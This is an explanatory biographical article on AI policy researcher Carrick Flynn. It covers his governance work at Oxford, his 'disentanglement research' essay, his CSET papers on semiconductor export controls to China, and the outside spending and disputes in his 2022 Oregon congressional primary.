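# Carrick Flynn: AI Governance Research and the 2022 Run for Congress

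## Who is Carrick Flynn, and what did he do at Oxford?

Carrick Flynn is an American lawyer and artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher. He graduated from the University of Oregon in 2008 and from Yale Law School in 2011, according to *Carrick Flynn* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. His first degree was in economics and international studies. In 2015 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University, where he worked on AI policy. Around 2019 he moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and continued that work. His CSET staff biography, *Carrick Flynn*, lists work for public interest organisations in eight countries, including three in Africa and three in Asia. In 2022 he sought the Democratic nomination for Oregon's new 6th congressional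 district and lost to Andrea Salinas.

Flynn has described himself as a member of the effective altruism (EA) community, a movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed much of its theory in Oxford. An early paper by Ord compared health programmes for people in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a funder who failed to prioritise could easily lose 99% of the good they could have done. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of FHI by one of its longest-serving researchers, Sandberg (2024) writes that effective altruists took up FHI's work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that FHI in turn began to choose its topics by asking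 where its work would make the most difference. Many people in the movement came to hold longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a leading moral priority.

Flynn's career made a similar turn. According to his campaign, he studied economics in the hope of helping others escape poverty and worked in economic development after law school. At Oxford he worked on AI governance, the study and design of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how AI is developed and used. Dafoe (2022) uses the term similarly in *AI Governance*, to cover both the norms and institutions themselves and the research and policy work meant to improve them. When Flynn started, people in the field more often called it AI strategy.

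### From office manager to the governance programme

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the risks of machines far more capable than people, and the institute's funding then rose substantially. Flynn arrived in 2015 as an office manager on a three-week temporary contract. He later wrote that he had flown from the United States on four days' notice for the chance to become fluent in the field. Sandberg quotes Bostrom, who remembered Flynn as a Yale law graduate who volunteered to help with "initially the lowest-level office tasks".

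By September 2017 Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was project manager of its AI strategy programme. Much of his work was administrative. Sandberg describes an administrator who needed 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Flynn, posting as carrickflynn on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that he was that administrator. He said he had spent three and a half years at FHI, and he blamed Oxford for the institute's closure in April 2024. Sandberg also blames the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, though he warns that his history is "not unbiased". Flynn acknowledged that a former colleague with four years' experience of the faculty divided the blame differently, and said he took that view seriously.

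The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at FHI. Researchers there had concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to adopt it, and might be racing each other at the time. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to establish the Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team and was renamed the Centre for the Governance of AI while still at the institute. On its *About us* page, GovAI describes its focus as the political challenges of AI systems whose long-term effects could be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. In 2021 the group left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation. Sandberg describes AI governance before then as a small team whose main institutional base was FHI. By 2024 the field had think tanks and research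 institutes around the world.

Accounts of Flynn's part in founding the centre differ. CSET calls him its "founding Assistant Director", a management post below the director, and so does his contributor biography at Brookings, *Carrick Flynn*. The two biographies may not be independent, since institutions usually write such notes from what the subject supplies. His campaign claimed more, stating in a survey response published by Ballotpedia that he "went on to co-found" the centre. Sandberg credits Dafoe with establishing the programme and shows Flynn in a photograph of nine people that illustrates its launch. There is good evidence that Flynn belonged to the small group that built the centre and that he managed much of its early business. "Co-founder" is a fair description if it means one of several people who got the organisation going, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that he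 and Dafoe led the centre as equals.

### The 2017 essay on careers

On 27 September 2017 Flynn published a forum essay for people who wanted to work on AI policy. He wrote in a personal capacity and called the essay his current best guess. It was partly discouraging, because he expected that most of his readers, including very talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for some time.

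The argument is that sound policy on advanced AI depends on an overall strategy, which in turn depends on answers to very large questions, such as how arms races over AI would unfold, how openly researchers should publish, and whether one power or several would end up controlling the technology. On this view, nobody had yet put most of these questions into a form that ordinary research could answer. Until someone did, the specialists who work out policies and the officials and lobbyists who carry them through had nothing firm to act on.

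Flynn called the missing work "disentanglement research". The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Disentanglement research*, credits him with coining the term and repeats his definition, research that disentangles ideas in a field "where the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined". Bostrom was his model for this kind of work. Flynn thought the ability was an aptitude, a little like an ear for languages, that people with other talents do not reliably have. He had no idea what made people good at it, and the only useful predictor he knew was past success. He counted himself among those who had tried it and failed.

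Ben Garfinkel, a colleague at FHI, supplied an example for the essay's endnotes, the question of which paths to advanced AI are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial technology did, or leap from roughly present-day systems to systems that outdo people at nearly everything. The truth would most likely not resemble either picture closely. Prominent writers had argued about this for years and had trouble conveying their views to one another because terms such as "artificial general intelligence" were so vague. A researcher would disentangle the question by sorting the possible paths into clearly separated scenarios. Others could then make definite claims, for instance that a given policy would help in two of the scenarios and do nothing in a third.

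In the meantime, Flynn advised against pushing for most specific policies. He did not think anyone knew whether patent and copyright law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether there should be a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents. He also worried that early choices would be hard to undo, since a legislature seldom passes the opposite of a law it has just been persuaded to adopt. He did recommend that governments fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added that they should pay for joint international research projects in neutral countries, though Miles Brundage, a reviewer, cautioned that big new projects could leak information and make the subject more political.

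The field also had too few organisations, and too few managers and administrators to run them, which made the first shortage worse. FHI alone needed to fill four operations posts within months. One reviewer pointed out that the problem was circular, because the field badly needed new institutions but could not know which ones to build until it had answered more of the basic questions.

Flynn advised everyone else to prepare. If the questions became clear late and AI arrived early, a large number of capable people might have only a short time to act. He told readers to build up skills and reputation, stay in touch with the EA community and look for positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, even if they were unlikely to get one. He also listed party and electoral politics as useful paths, four and a half years before he entered a primary himself.

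The essay drew 28 comments, several of them about its central term. Sharkey thought the concept valid but wrote that it was "itself asking for further disentanglement". Another reader had found no mention of the word on the websites of FHI and a second research institute, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. When asked which existing discipline came closest, Flynn named very good analytic philosophy, and suggested Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy, Ronald Coase's in economics and perhaps Richard Feynman's. In June 2019 a forum user was still asking for a definition, in *How would you define disentanglement research*, and had only Flynn's original sentence to go on, in which he called the phrase a "squishy made-up term". The complaint was fair, because Flynn was asking for people with a rare ability that he could recognise only in finished work, so newcomers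 had little way of knowing whether to try.

Other readers doubted that waiting was wise. One, who claimed an inside view of Washington, argued that if careful researchers held back, governments would take less considered policies from people who cared less about getting them right. China had published a national AI strategy that summer, and American think tanks were hiring. This reader added that those who spoke early would be more likely to be heard later. Another reader argued that AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, which people learn by working with them. If ten clever outsiders theorised about the medical profession, this reader wrote, they would produce nonsense that anyone with years of experience in it could refute in minutes. Both objections were more serious than the one about vocabulary, because they challenged Flynn's proposal to work on strategy before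 policy. Flynn himself soon departed from that order at CSET, where he wrote about specific controls on trade in computer chips.

The essay is now marked "No longer endorsed" at the top, with no name, date or reason given. Flynn does not mention the label in any of his comments on the forum, and he did not provide the updated assessment that a reader requested three years after publication. The essay is good evidence of what he thought in 2017, but it is unknown which parts he or anyone else later rejected.

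### The vector field paper

Flynn had already worked on a paper of roughly the kind he was calling for. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) examines what good policy would look like if machines far beyond human intelligence arrived this century. The first version dates from 2016, and the final one appeared in an Oxford University Press volume on AI ethics. The paper takes the arrival of superintelligence as a premise and does not argue that it is likely.

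Because people disagree about what a good future would be, the three authors looked for directions of change that people with very different views could accept, rather than starting from one moral theory. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space. Here the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows how someone holding that position should shift given the prospect of superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks that governments today should give economic equality a certain emphasis, X, and that superintelligence would bring special circumstances, Y. The task is to find the function *f* that turns the old emphasis into the new one, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(X). The function might simply add a fixed amount to X, in which case egalitarians and free-marketeers should both care more about equality than they do now, but would still disagree about how much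 it matters.

The method works only if *f* has some pattern. If superintelligence had a different and unrelated implication for every ideology, *f* would be just a lookup table, and analysts would have to go back to arguing about first principles. The method also excludes advice that would defeat itself if everybody took it. For example, new technology might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but nobody would want a policy of more attacks by both.

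One of the resulting recommendations is "universal benefit", which means that everyone alive during the transition should receive some share of the gains. The paper's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she shares that risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. This conclusion applies only to those who give fairness some weight, as most moral outlooks do, and it does not depend on any view about how equal incomes should be in general.

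In a related recommendation, *f* takes a different form. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, it would hardly matter how generous the powerful were, as long as their generosity was above zero. The policy priority would shift from raising average altruism to keeping it above zero.

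The paper's list calls for both fast progress and great caution but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so two governments could follow it faithfully and do opposite things. Its authors leave concrete proposals to later research and don't claim that the list is complete. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's commentary, found the paper's purpose uncertain because its authors gave no idea of how much of the important ground they thought they had covered. An FHI case study for REF 2021, the national assessment of research at British universities, lists the paper among its underlying publications.

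Flynn also co-wrote two other well-known papers in these years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which had many co-authors, described how attackers could use AI against digital, physical and political security. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written with Cullen O'Keefe and four others, proposed a way to spread the gains from advanced AI across humanity instead of leaving them with private companies.

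## What did he do at CSET, and was he one of its founders?

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET, a think tank that would give policymakers nonpartisan technical advice on emerging technologies and security, beginning with AI. The grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funded in part by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

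Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and thought that good advice could affect whether such action did good or harm. It also believed that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and can make an arms race worse. But the funder worried that the risks of advanced AI were still too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice, and that a centre linking AI with security might bring on regulation too soon. Flynn had given similar reasons for caution in his 2017 essay.

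### The co-founder claim

Some accounts call Flynn a co-founder of CSET, but the early documents do not support this. Open Philanthropy names seven members of Matheny's founding team, including Helen Toner, the director of strategy, and Dewey Murdick, who later succeeded Matheny, but it does not name Flynn. It also mentions "other founding team members", who may have included him. An early copy of the centre's staff page survives in LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, an entry in a database of links between influential people and organisations. The staff page lists Matheny as founding director and Flynn as a research fellow, and the biography of Flynn that CSET still publishes gives him the same title.

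The best evidence that Flynn did not co-found CSET comes from his own campaign, which had every reason to claim the credit if he had earned it. In a single sentence of its Ballotpedia survey response, the campaign called him a co-founder of GovAI but said only that he "joined" Georgetown as research faculty. The mistake may have started with his CSET biography, where "founding Assistant Director" refers to the Oxford centre, but a hasty reader could easily think it refers to CSET.

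He did arrive early. Some accounts say he moved in 2018, and by his own count of three and a half years at FHI, he would have left there around the turn of that year. In a report on its first three years, CSET says it had two employees in December 2018 but doesn't name them. By the time of its *2023 Annual Report*, it had more than 60.

CSET took a public position on export controls in the month it was founded. These are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology to other countries. The Commerce Department had asked for comments on whether to restrict exports of emerging technologies, and Matheny (2019) replied for CSET on 10 January in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. Matheny, CSET's director, was the only signatory, and Flynn's name does not appear. Thirteen months later Flynn published a longer version of the same argument, with many of the same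 figures and some of the same sentences. He may have drafted the letter for Matheny to sign, or built on a text that others had written. His paper has the document number 20190001, which looks like the first in the centre's 2019 series, so the project was probably among its earliest. The record supports calling him an early research fellow at CSET, and perhaps a member of its founding team, but not a co-founder.

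### Which export controls would work

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) considered each ingredient of AI separately and asked what would happen if the United States restricted its export. He used "AI" to mean artificial neural networks, systems that learn a task from examples.

He expected controls on general-purpose software to fail. Companies such as Google and Facebook build libraries of AI code and give them away, partly to sell related products and partly because outside programmers improve the code for free. Flynn compared such a library to a machinist's shop where other people make specialised tools. A company that sells software has a reason to fight piracy, but these companies want their code to spread, and researchers all over the world already have it.

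He also thought such controls would do harm. Compliance would cost start-ups more, relative to their size, than large firms. American law also treats sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a broad rule could shut foreign researchers out of American laboratories. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. The government's relations with AI researchers were already poor, and Flynn pointed to the outcry in 2019 when OpenAI declined to release one of its models for fear of misuse. If researchers objected to one company's voluntary restraint, they would probably resent a legal ban more.

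Software built for a particular purpose, such as censorship or surveillance, was a better target for controls. Its makers sell it and want to prevent copying, which makes enforcement easier. The same was true of algorithms already trained for a sensitive task, and some data sets had direct military uses. Flynn thought that existing American control lists already covered these things or could with small extensions. He also suggested that narrow controls would please AI researchers, many of whom disliked state oppression, though part of his evidence for their views was a conversation with one researcher at OpenAI.

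His main recommendation concerned the machines that make computer chips. AI needs a lot of computing power, which increasingly comes from specialised chips that only very advanced equipment can produce. US firms had 47% of the world market for this equipment, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms 17%, with most of the rest in South Korea and Germany. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of one kind of photolithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. It built a few dozen a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with orders. A country cut off from such machines could not easily copy them, and they are too large and rare to smuggle or steal unnoticed.

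Flynn argued that broad controls on chips themselves would backfire unless controls on chipmaking equipment came first. A country that can no longer buy foreign chips will pay its own companies to make them, which economists call import substitution, and those companies gain the money and experience that the foreign seller has lost. If the country cannot buy the machines either, its companies have little to build with. Until strict equipment controls were in place, he wanted to limit chip sales only for particular uses and buyers, such as armed forces. Continued sales would also preserve American influence over China, since a supplier can threaten to stop selling only while the customer still needs the supplier.

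His example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. By his account, American export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, so China used a locally designed chip. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and it remained so for two years. Intel had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to the Chinese chip industry. Flynn added that the local manufacturer may have made the chips with imported American equipment, which would fit his theory, but he could not establish which company had made them.

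The example is weaker than it looks. Flynn dated the ban to 2016, as Matheny's letter had done, but the press report he cited for it is from April 2015. The report he cited for the speed record is from June 2016. Engineers usually need several years to design an advanced processor, so work on the Chinese chip had probably started before the ban. The ban may have given extra business to a project that was going ahead anyway.

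His case for equipment controls has a similar gap. Flynn noted that existing controls had not led China to develop much equipment of its own, and he thought this was probably because the task was difficult. But he also reported that governments usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best. Chinese firms that could still buy nearly everything they wanted had little reason to spend billions on replacements, so their behaviour was poor evidence of how they would respond to stricter controls.

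Flynn opened the paper with the risks to security if democracies lost their lead in AI. He did not discuss whether trying to hold China back might intensify the kind of arms race he had wanted governments to avoid in 2017.

### China's dependence on imported machines

Two months later Flynn and Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow and former intellectual property lawyer, published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* with the Brookings Institution. The paper developed the equipment proposal into a fuller plan. Khan and Flynn (2020) began by explaining that as transistors shrink, chips become faster and cheaper to run, but the factories become so expensive that most companies drop out. They counted 94 companies with existing or planned capacity to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or less, the standard of 1999, and only three at 5 nanometres,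 the standard of 2020. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion. If the world had room for only a few, it mattered whether they were in democracies or in China.

China had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, but most of it was old, and the share fell to 3% when Khan and Flynn gave more weight to advanced production. The Chinese government planned to spend $150 billion on the industry over ten years. Subsidies to SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, exceeded 40% of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3% at Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. But the money went mostly into factories. By 2017 one state fund had spent $8.3 billion on them and only about $1 billion on equipment and materials. China made about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment, so a subsidised factory still needed foreign machines, which could account for as much as 80% of the cost of building it.

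The two authors therefore asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to act together. Their first priority was photolithography machines capable of making transistors of 45 nanometres or less. Exporting these machines already required a licence, and the authors wanted governments to stop granting licences for China. The Dutch had recently declined to renew one for ASML's most advanced model, which the authors praised as a start. For other equipment that the allies dominated, they wanted officials to deny licences by default. The plan depended on the allies' agreement, because American controls alone would have left more than half of the world's supply untouched. To help secure that agreement, the authors suggested joint research funding.

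They kept Flynn's earlier advice that democracies should continue selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use but refuse sales to its military and surveillance system. The commercial sales were meant to keep Chinese factories from gaining a captive market.

Khan and Flynn estimated that the controls could cut China's share of world capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its quality-adjusted share from 3% to 0.2%. They assumed that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below as its imported machines wore out. The estimates therefore show how much China would lose if the policy worked completely, but not how likely that was. Their reasons for optimism were qualitative, and included China's shortage of experienced engineers and the established firms' long head start. They also expected equipment makers to lose little revenue in the long run, because the world would need as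 many chips as before and factories elsewhere would buy the machines instead. They acknowledged that the makers would lose heavily subsidised Chinese orders in the short run.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of chips and chipmaking technology to China (Atlantic Council, *US China Semiconductor Standoff*, 2023). As of June 2026 American policy was still to keep the most advanced chips out of China. But Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who favours strict controls, complained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that policy and enforcement had drifted.

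CSET claims in a report on its first three years that its semiconductor research contributed to the CHIPS for America Act, a law to support domestic chipmaking, and to the final report of a national commission on AI. It credits the research as a whole, and there is no good evidence that Flynn influenced either the law or the commission's report. CSET's report also profiles Khan, who by then was working at the National Security Council on loan from the university.

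### Pandemic policy

Four of the five publications on Flynn's CSET page are about export controls. The fifth is about how to judge whether China or the United States has better data for military AI. None is about pandemics, the issue he later ran for Congress on. He did his pandemic work largely out of public view, and most accounts of it come from Flynn himself or from people who wanted him to win.

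Accounts differ on when Flynn began studying pandemics. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?*, reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting that he began in 2015. Gabe Bankman-Fried, who ran an advocacy group called Guarding Against Pandemics, told VanderHart that Flynn was among the few people who cared about pandemics before COVID-19. But Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's boss at Oxford and later a grantmaker for pandemic preparedness at Open Philanthropy, recalled Flynn turning to the subject during the pandemic. These accounts could both be true if Flynn's earlier interest was a sideline.

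In September 2021 the White House published a $65.3 billion plan to prepare the country for future pandemics. Early that year, Flynn had helped draft a report that informed the plan. VanderHart wrote that he "helped write a policy that landed in a recent White House proposal", but did not identify the policy's other authors or quote an official who had used it. Helping with the report was a smaller contribution than writing the plan, and it is unclear how much of the text he wrote.

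Flynn told The Hill, in *Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon House contest*, that he had worked with Open Philanthropy on a pandemic measure that was in an early draft of the bipartisan infrastructure bill but that Congress dropped from the final version. VanderHart treated this measure and the White House proposal as the same thing. That is unlikely, because the Senate passed the bill in August 2021, a month before the White House published its plan. The dropped measure was probably an earlier proposal with some of the same content.

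Flynn has also described marking up draft bills for congressional staff, and his campaign said on Ballotpedia that he had advised Congress and the White House on pandemic preparedness and technology jobs. These claims are plausible, since congressional aides often ask outside specialists for comments. But they are hard to check because aides rarely credit those specialists in public, and neither VanderHart nor The Hill quotes a legislator or aide who confirms them.

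The failure of the larger plan is better documented than Flynn's part in it. By early 2022 Congress had funded almost none of the $65.3 billion. No member had made the spending a main priority, though none openly opposed it. Flynn told VanderHart that the neglect was "insanity" and that he wanted to go back and get that part right, a key reason he decided to run.

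## How was the 2022 campaign fought and paid for?

Oregon gained a sixth seat in the House of Representatives after the 2020 census. The new district ran from Portland's southwestern suburbs past Salem, the state capital, and west to the Coast Range. It leaned Democratic and had no incumbent, so the winner of the Democratic primary on 17 May 2022 would be the favourite in November. Nine Democrats ran, and Oregon does not hold runoffs (OPB, 2022), so a candidate could win the primary with far less than half the vote.

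The frontrunner was Andrea Salinas, a state representative who had worked for the Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid. Her rivals included state representative Teresa Alonso Leon, former county commissioner Loretta Smith, physician Kathleen Harder, and Intel engineer Matt West. Cody Reynolds, an army veteran and cryptocurrency investor, put about $2.7 million of his own money into the race.

Flynn entered the race at the start of February. He had moved back to Oregon during the pandemic and had never held office. The survey his campaign sent to Ballotpedia on 2 February listed "good, green jobs" first, then recovery from COVID-19 and the prevention of future pandemics. VanderHart noticed that his website also put pandemics below technology jobs, health care and bipartisanship. Flynn promised to bring advanced manufacturing to Oregon and supported clean energy and abortion rights. His campaign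 often talked about his childhood poverty in the timber town of Vernonia, the flood that destroyed his family's home, and the scholarship that sent him to university.

Flynn's national backers cared more about his pandemic work. Open Philanthropy paid him $43,347.50 for that work in 2021, according to the *Financial Disclosure Report* (2022) he filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives.

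### How outside money works

In 2022, federal law let one person give a candidate up to $2,900 per election, or $5,800 across the primary and general elections. The candidate's campaign controls this money. Outside groups can spend unlimited amounts for or against a candidate if they don't consult any campaign, and this spending is called an independent expenditure. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent expenditures by corporations and unions, reasoning that spending a candidate does not control cannot corrupt the candidate. A lower court then allowed groups to collect unlimited donations for independent expenditures, which made super PACs possible.

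If a super PAC coordinates with a candidate, the law treats its spending as a contribution, which is illegal if it exceeds the cap. Justia's summary of the federal appeals case *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC* (2024) describes such an allegation against a Florida senator.

Protect Our Future started in January 2022, shortly before Flynn entered the race. FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), classes it as a hybrid PAC, a super PAC that may also give capped sums directly to candidates from a separate bank account. It had made no such gifts by July, so in practice it operated as an ordinary super PAC. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had supplied $23 million of the $28 million the PAC had raised by the end of June. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had worked for Guarding Against Pandemics, which Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran.

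Theodore Schleifer described the PAC's origins in a story for the news site Puck, excerpted by Election Law Blog. After Senator Joe Manchin blocked a large spending bill, the brothers and their advisers decided to back a pandemic-prevention initiative in California and to elect a few members of Congress who would put the issue above everything else. Flynn was a good match for the second goal.

### Who spent what

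Three other outside groups spent heavily in the primary. House Majority PAC, the super PAC allied with Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other House Democratic leaders, supported Flynn. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, and the LCV Victory Fund, an affiliate of the League of Conservation Voters, supported Salinas. A fourth group, Justice Unites Us, which said it supported Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, paid for canvassing for Flynn.

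| Group | Purpose | Spending in the primary |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | For Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future | Against Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC | For Flynn | $939,477 |
| Justice Unites Us | For Flynn | $846,581 |
| BOLD PAC | For Salinas | $1,028,301 |
| LCV Victory Fund | For Salinas | $199,137 |

These figures come from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The news organisation ProPublica compiled most of them in *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* and *Oregon's 6th District House Race*. Its page on the race omits Justice Unites Us, whose figure comes from the group's own *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022).

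Outside groups spent about $12.2 million promoting Flynn, or $13.2 million including attacks on Salinas. His own campaign raised and spent $1.15 million.

Press totals vary because reporters counted different things. The $11.4 million "for Flynn" combines Protect Our Future's spending in support of him with its spending on attacks against Salinas, while totals of $13 million also include spending by the other two groups. Flynn never received or controlled the money, though some reports described it as donations to his campaign. Donations of that size would have been illegal.

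Protect Our Future spent about $5.8 million on television time in support of Flynn, $2.7 million on digital advertising, about $870,000 on direct mail and $460,000 on radio. Most of the rest went on producing advertisements, with smaller sums for phone calls and yard signs. The first purchases in ProPublica's list date from 22 February. Salinas told NPR in May that Flynn had been on the air for about 12 weeks and that she had been on for about three.

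Protect Our Future accounted for only about 1% of the $2.25 billion in independent expenditures that the FEC (2023) counted across all federal races in 2021 and 2022. But it spent nearly half of its money on one House primary, in which about 71,000 people voted.

Voters did not learn who had paid for the Justice Unites Us canvassing until after the primary. Because the group received its money on 1 April, it did not have to name its donor until 20 May, three days after the vote. It then named Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy organisation, which told the Portland newspaper Willamette Week that it knew nothing about the donation. Justice Unites Us called the entry a "typo" and filed a corrected report naming Protect Our Future as its only donor, according to the newspaper's article *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*. Flynn's campaign had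 earlier passed on a statement from Justice Unites Us that he would be the ally Asian American voters deserved. The group had supported no other candidate, and its spending made his support look broader than it was.

### The protest against House Majority PAC

On 11 April the other candidates learned that House Majority PAC had bought roughly $1 million of advertising for Flynn. Salinas, Alonso Leon, Smith, West, Harder and Reynolds condemned the decision in a joint statement as "unprecedented and inappropriate", according to VanderHart (2022), *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite in Oregon's new congressional district*. "Unprecedented" was a slight exaggeration, because the PAC had taken sides, though very rarely, in a few other recent primaries, according to *Bitter feuds and crypto ties*, an NPR story republished by Michigan Public.

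Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who had not endorsed anyone, called the intervention "flat-out wrong". Much of the anger was about race. About a fifth of the district's residents were Latino, the highest share in the state, and three of the candidates were women of color with experience in public office. Salinas told Axios that the PAC had not widely offered the chance to seek its support (*Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary*). Smith accused party leaders of taking Black women for granted.

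House Majority PAC replied that it was doing "whatever it takes" to keep the House and that supporting Flynn was a step towards that goal. It did not explain why he would be a stronger candidate in November than Salinas. Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, said the advertising had surprised the campaign too, and took it as a sign of confidence in him.

Flynn's opponents suspected that Democratic leaders were helping him in return for Bankman-Fried's money. Bankman-Fried gave House Majority PAC $6 million, probably in April. Bloomberg's *Crypto's Bankman-Fried Gave $16 Million to Super PACs in April* (2022) reports that $10 million of the $16 million went to Protect Our Future, which leaves exactly $6 million. If he did give it in April, the gift and the advertising came within weeks of each other.

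The timing would fit party leaders hoping to please a rich donor just as well as it would fit a bargain. West's campaign manager, Robin Logsdon, admitted that he was speculating. That October, Willamette Week went further in *Outside Spending Dominates in Oregon's Congressional Swing Districts* (2022), reporting that Bankman-Fried's hint of spending up to $1 billion had convinced Pelosi to support Flynn. But Bankman-Fried made that remark on a podcast in May, after the primary, so it could have influenced the decision only if he had said something similar in private beforehand.

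### The coordination complaint

West's campaign had already asked the FEC to investigate Flynn. In a letter of 1 March, it pointed out that Protect Our Future had sent an advertisement to television stations on 17 February, the same day that Flynn's campaign posted a YouTube video with some of the same footage. Logsdon argued that the PAC must have obtained the footage from the campaign before the video was public.

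The campaign said it had posted a 58-second video with the relevant shots on 4 February. The video was private when Willamette Week first reported the complaint in *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon's New Seat*. The campaign then made it public again and provided YouTube statistics as evidence that it had been public in February. Balwit called the complaint "frivolous", and Sadowsky said that all of the PAC's advertisements used publicly available material.

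If the statistics were accurate, the PAC had 13 days to find and use the footage, which would answer the charge. The video had only about 116 views, but a group planning to spend millions on a candidate would naturally watch his YouTube channel. Flynn's website also linked to a page of videos and photographs that anyone could use. Campaigns often post material this way for friendly super PACs to find, so that the campaign and the PAC can help each other without private contact.

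The outcome of the complaint is unknown. Even a dismissal would be little evidence of whether coordination took place. Campaign Legal Center's *The Illusion of Independence* (2023), a report by a group that favours stricter rules, argues that super PACs routinely coordinate with campaigns and that the FEC does almost nothing about it. In the Florida case, the FEC dismissed the complaint and the appeals court let the dismissal stand.

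Flynn said throughout that he had never met or spoken to Sam Bankman-Fried. In *Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash*, an interview with Willamette Week, he said he had known Gabe Bankman-Fried since at least 2019. When asked whether he and Gabe had discussed a run for Congress, he said he had "talked to basically everyone before this started". He told VanderHart that he had not spoken to anyone at the super PAC either, though Sadowsky had donated to his campaign. These statements are consistent with one another. Knowing a donor's brother is legal, and the ban covers cooperation over the spending itself.

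In the same interview, Flynn called campaign finance "a bad system" and said he would gladly help reform it. But he would not say whether independent expenditures were good for democracy, even after the reporters asked several times.

### Was it about cryptocurrency?

Many people in Oregon assumed that Bankman-Fried wanted a vote in Congress for the cryptocurrency industry, which Congress was then considering how to regulate. He was due to testify to a House committee in the week before the primary. Reynolds told NPR that the race would test whether a billionaire could buy a friend a seat and have him "vote in my interest". Bankman-Fried told NPR by email, "Pandemics are bad; preventing them is good!"

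*Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, linked 16 of the 27 candidates the PAC had endorsed to cryptocurrency, through friendly statements, industry donations or seats on relevant committees. It listed Flynn among the other 11 and noted that he had been careful not to comment on the subject. Commenters objected that the count meant little unless compared with how many other politicians had similar links, and the author agreed to correct a claim about committee seats. Stronger evidence came from another commenter, who found that eight of the 14 candidates supported by Web3Forward, a cryptocurrency PAC, were also on Protect Our Future's list.

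This suggests that business interests may have influenced some of the PAC's choices, but there is little sign of it in Flynn's case. He had worked on pandemic policy and had no known position on cryptocurrency. The more serious worry was that he might feel indebted to a donor if he won. One commenter argued that politicians know who paid for their victory and who will decide whether to pay again, so they may feel indebted even if the donor's motives were entirely charitable.

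### Flynn's record and remarks

Willamette Week reported in April that Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections open to him, the general elections of 2008 and 2016 (*Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted in Oregon*). Balwit replied that Flynn had spent many years working abroad and had voted in a county recall election a few weeks earlier. Jeanne Atkins, a Democrat and former Oregon secretary of state, thought the record showed that he had not cared about politics until he decided to run. Working abroad was only a partial excuse, because Oregon mails ballots to registered voters overseas and Flynn was back in the state when he missed the 2020 presidential election.

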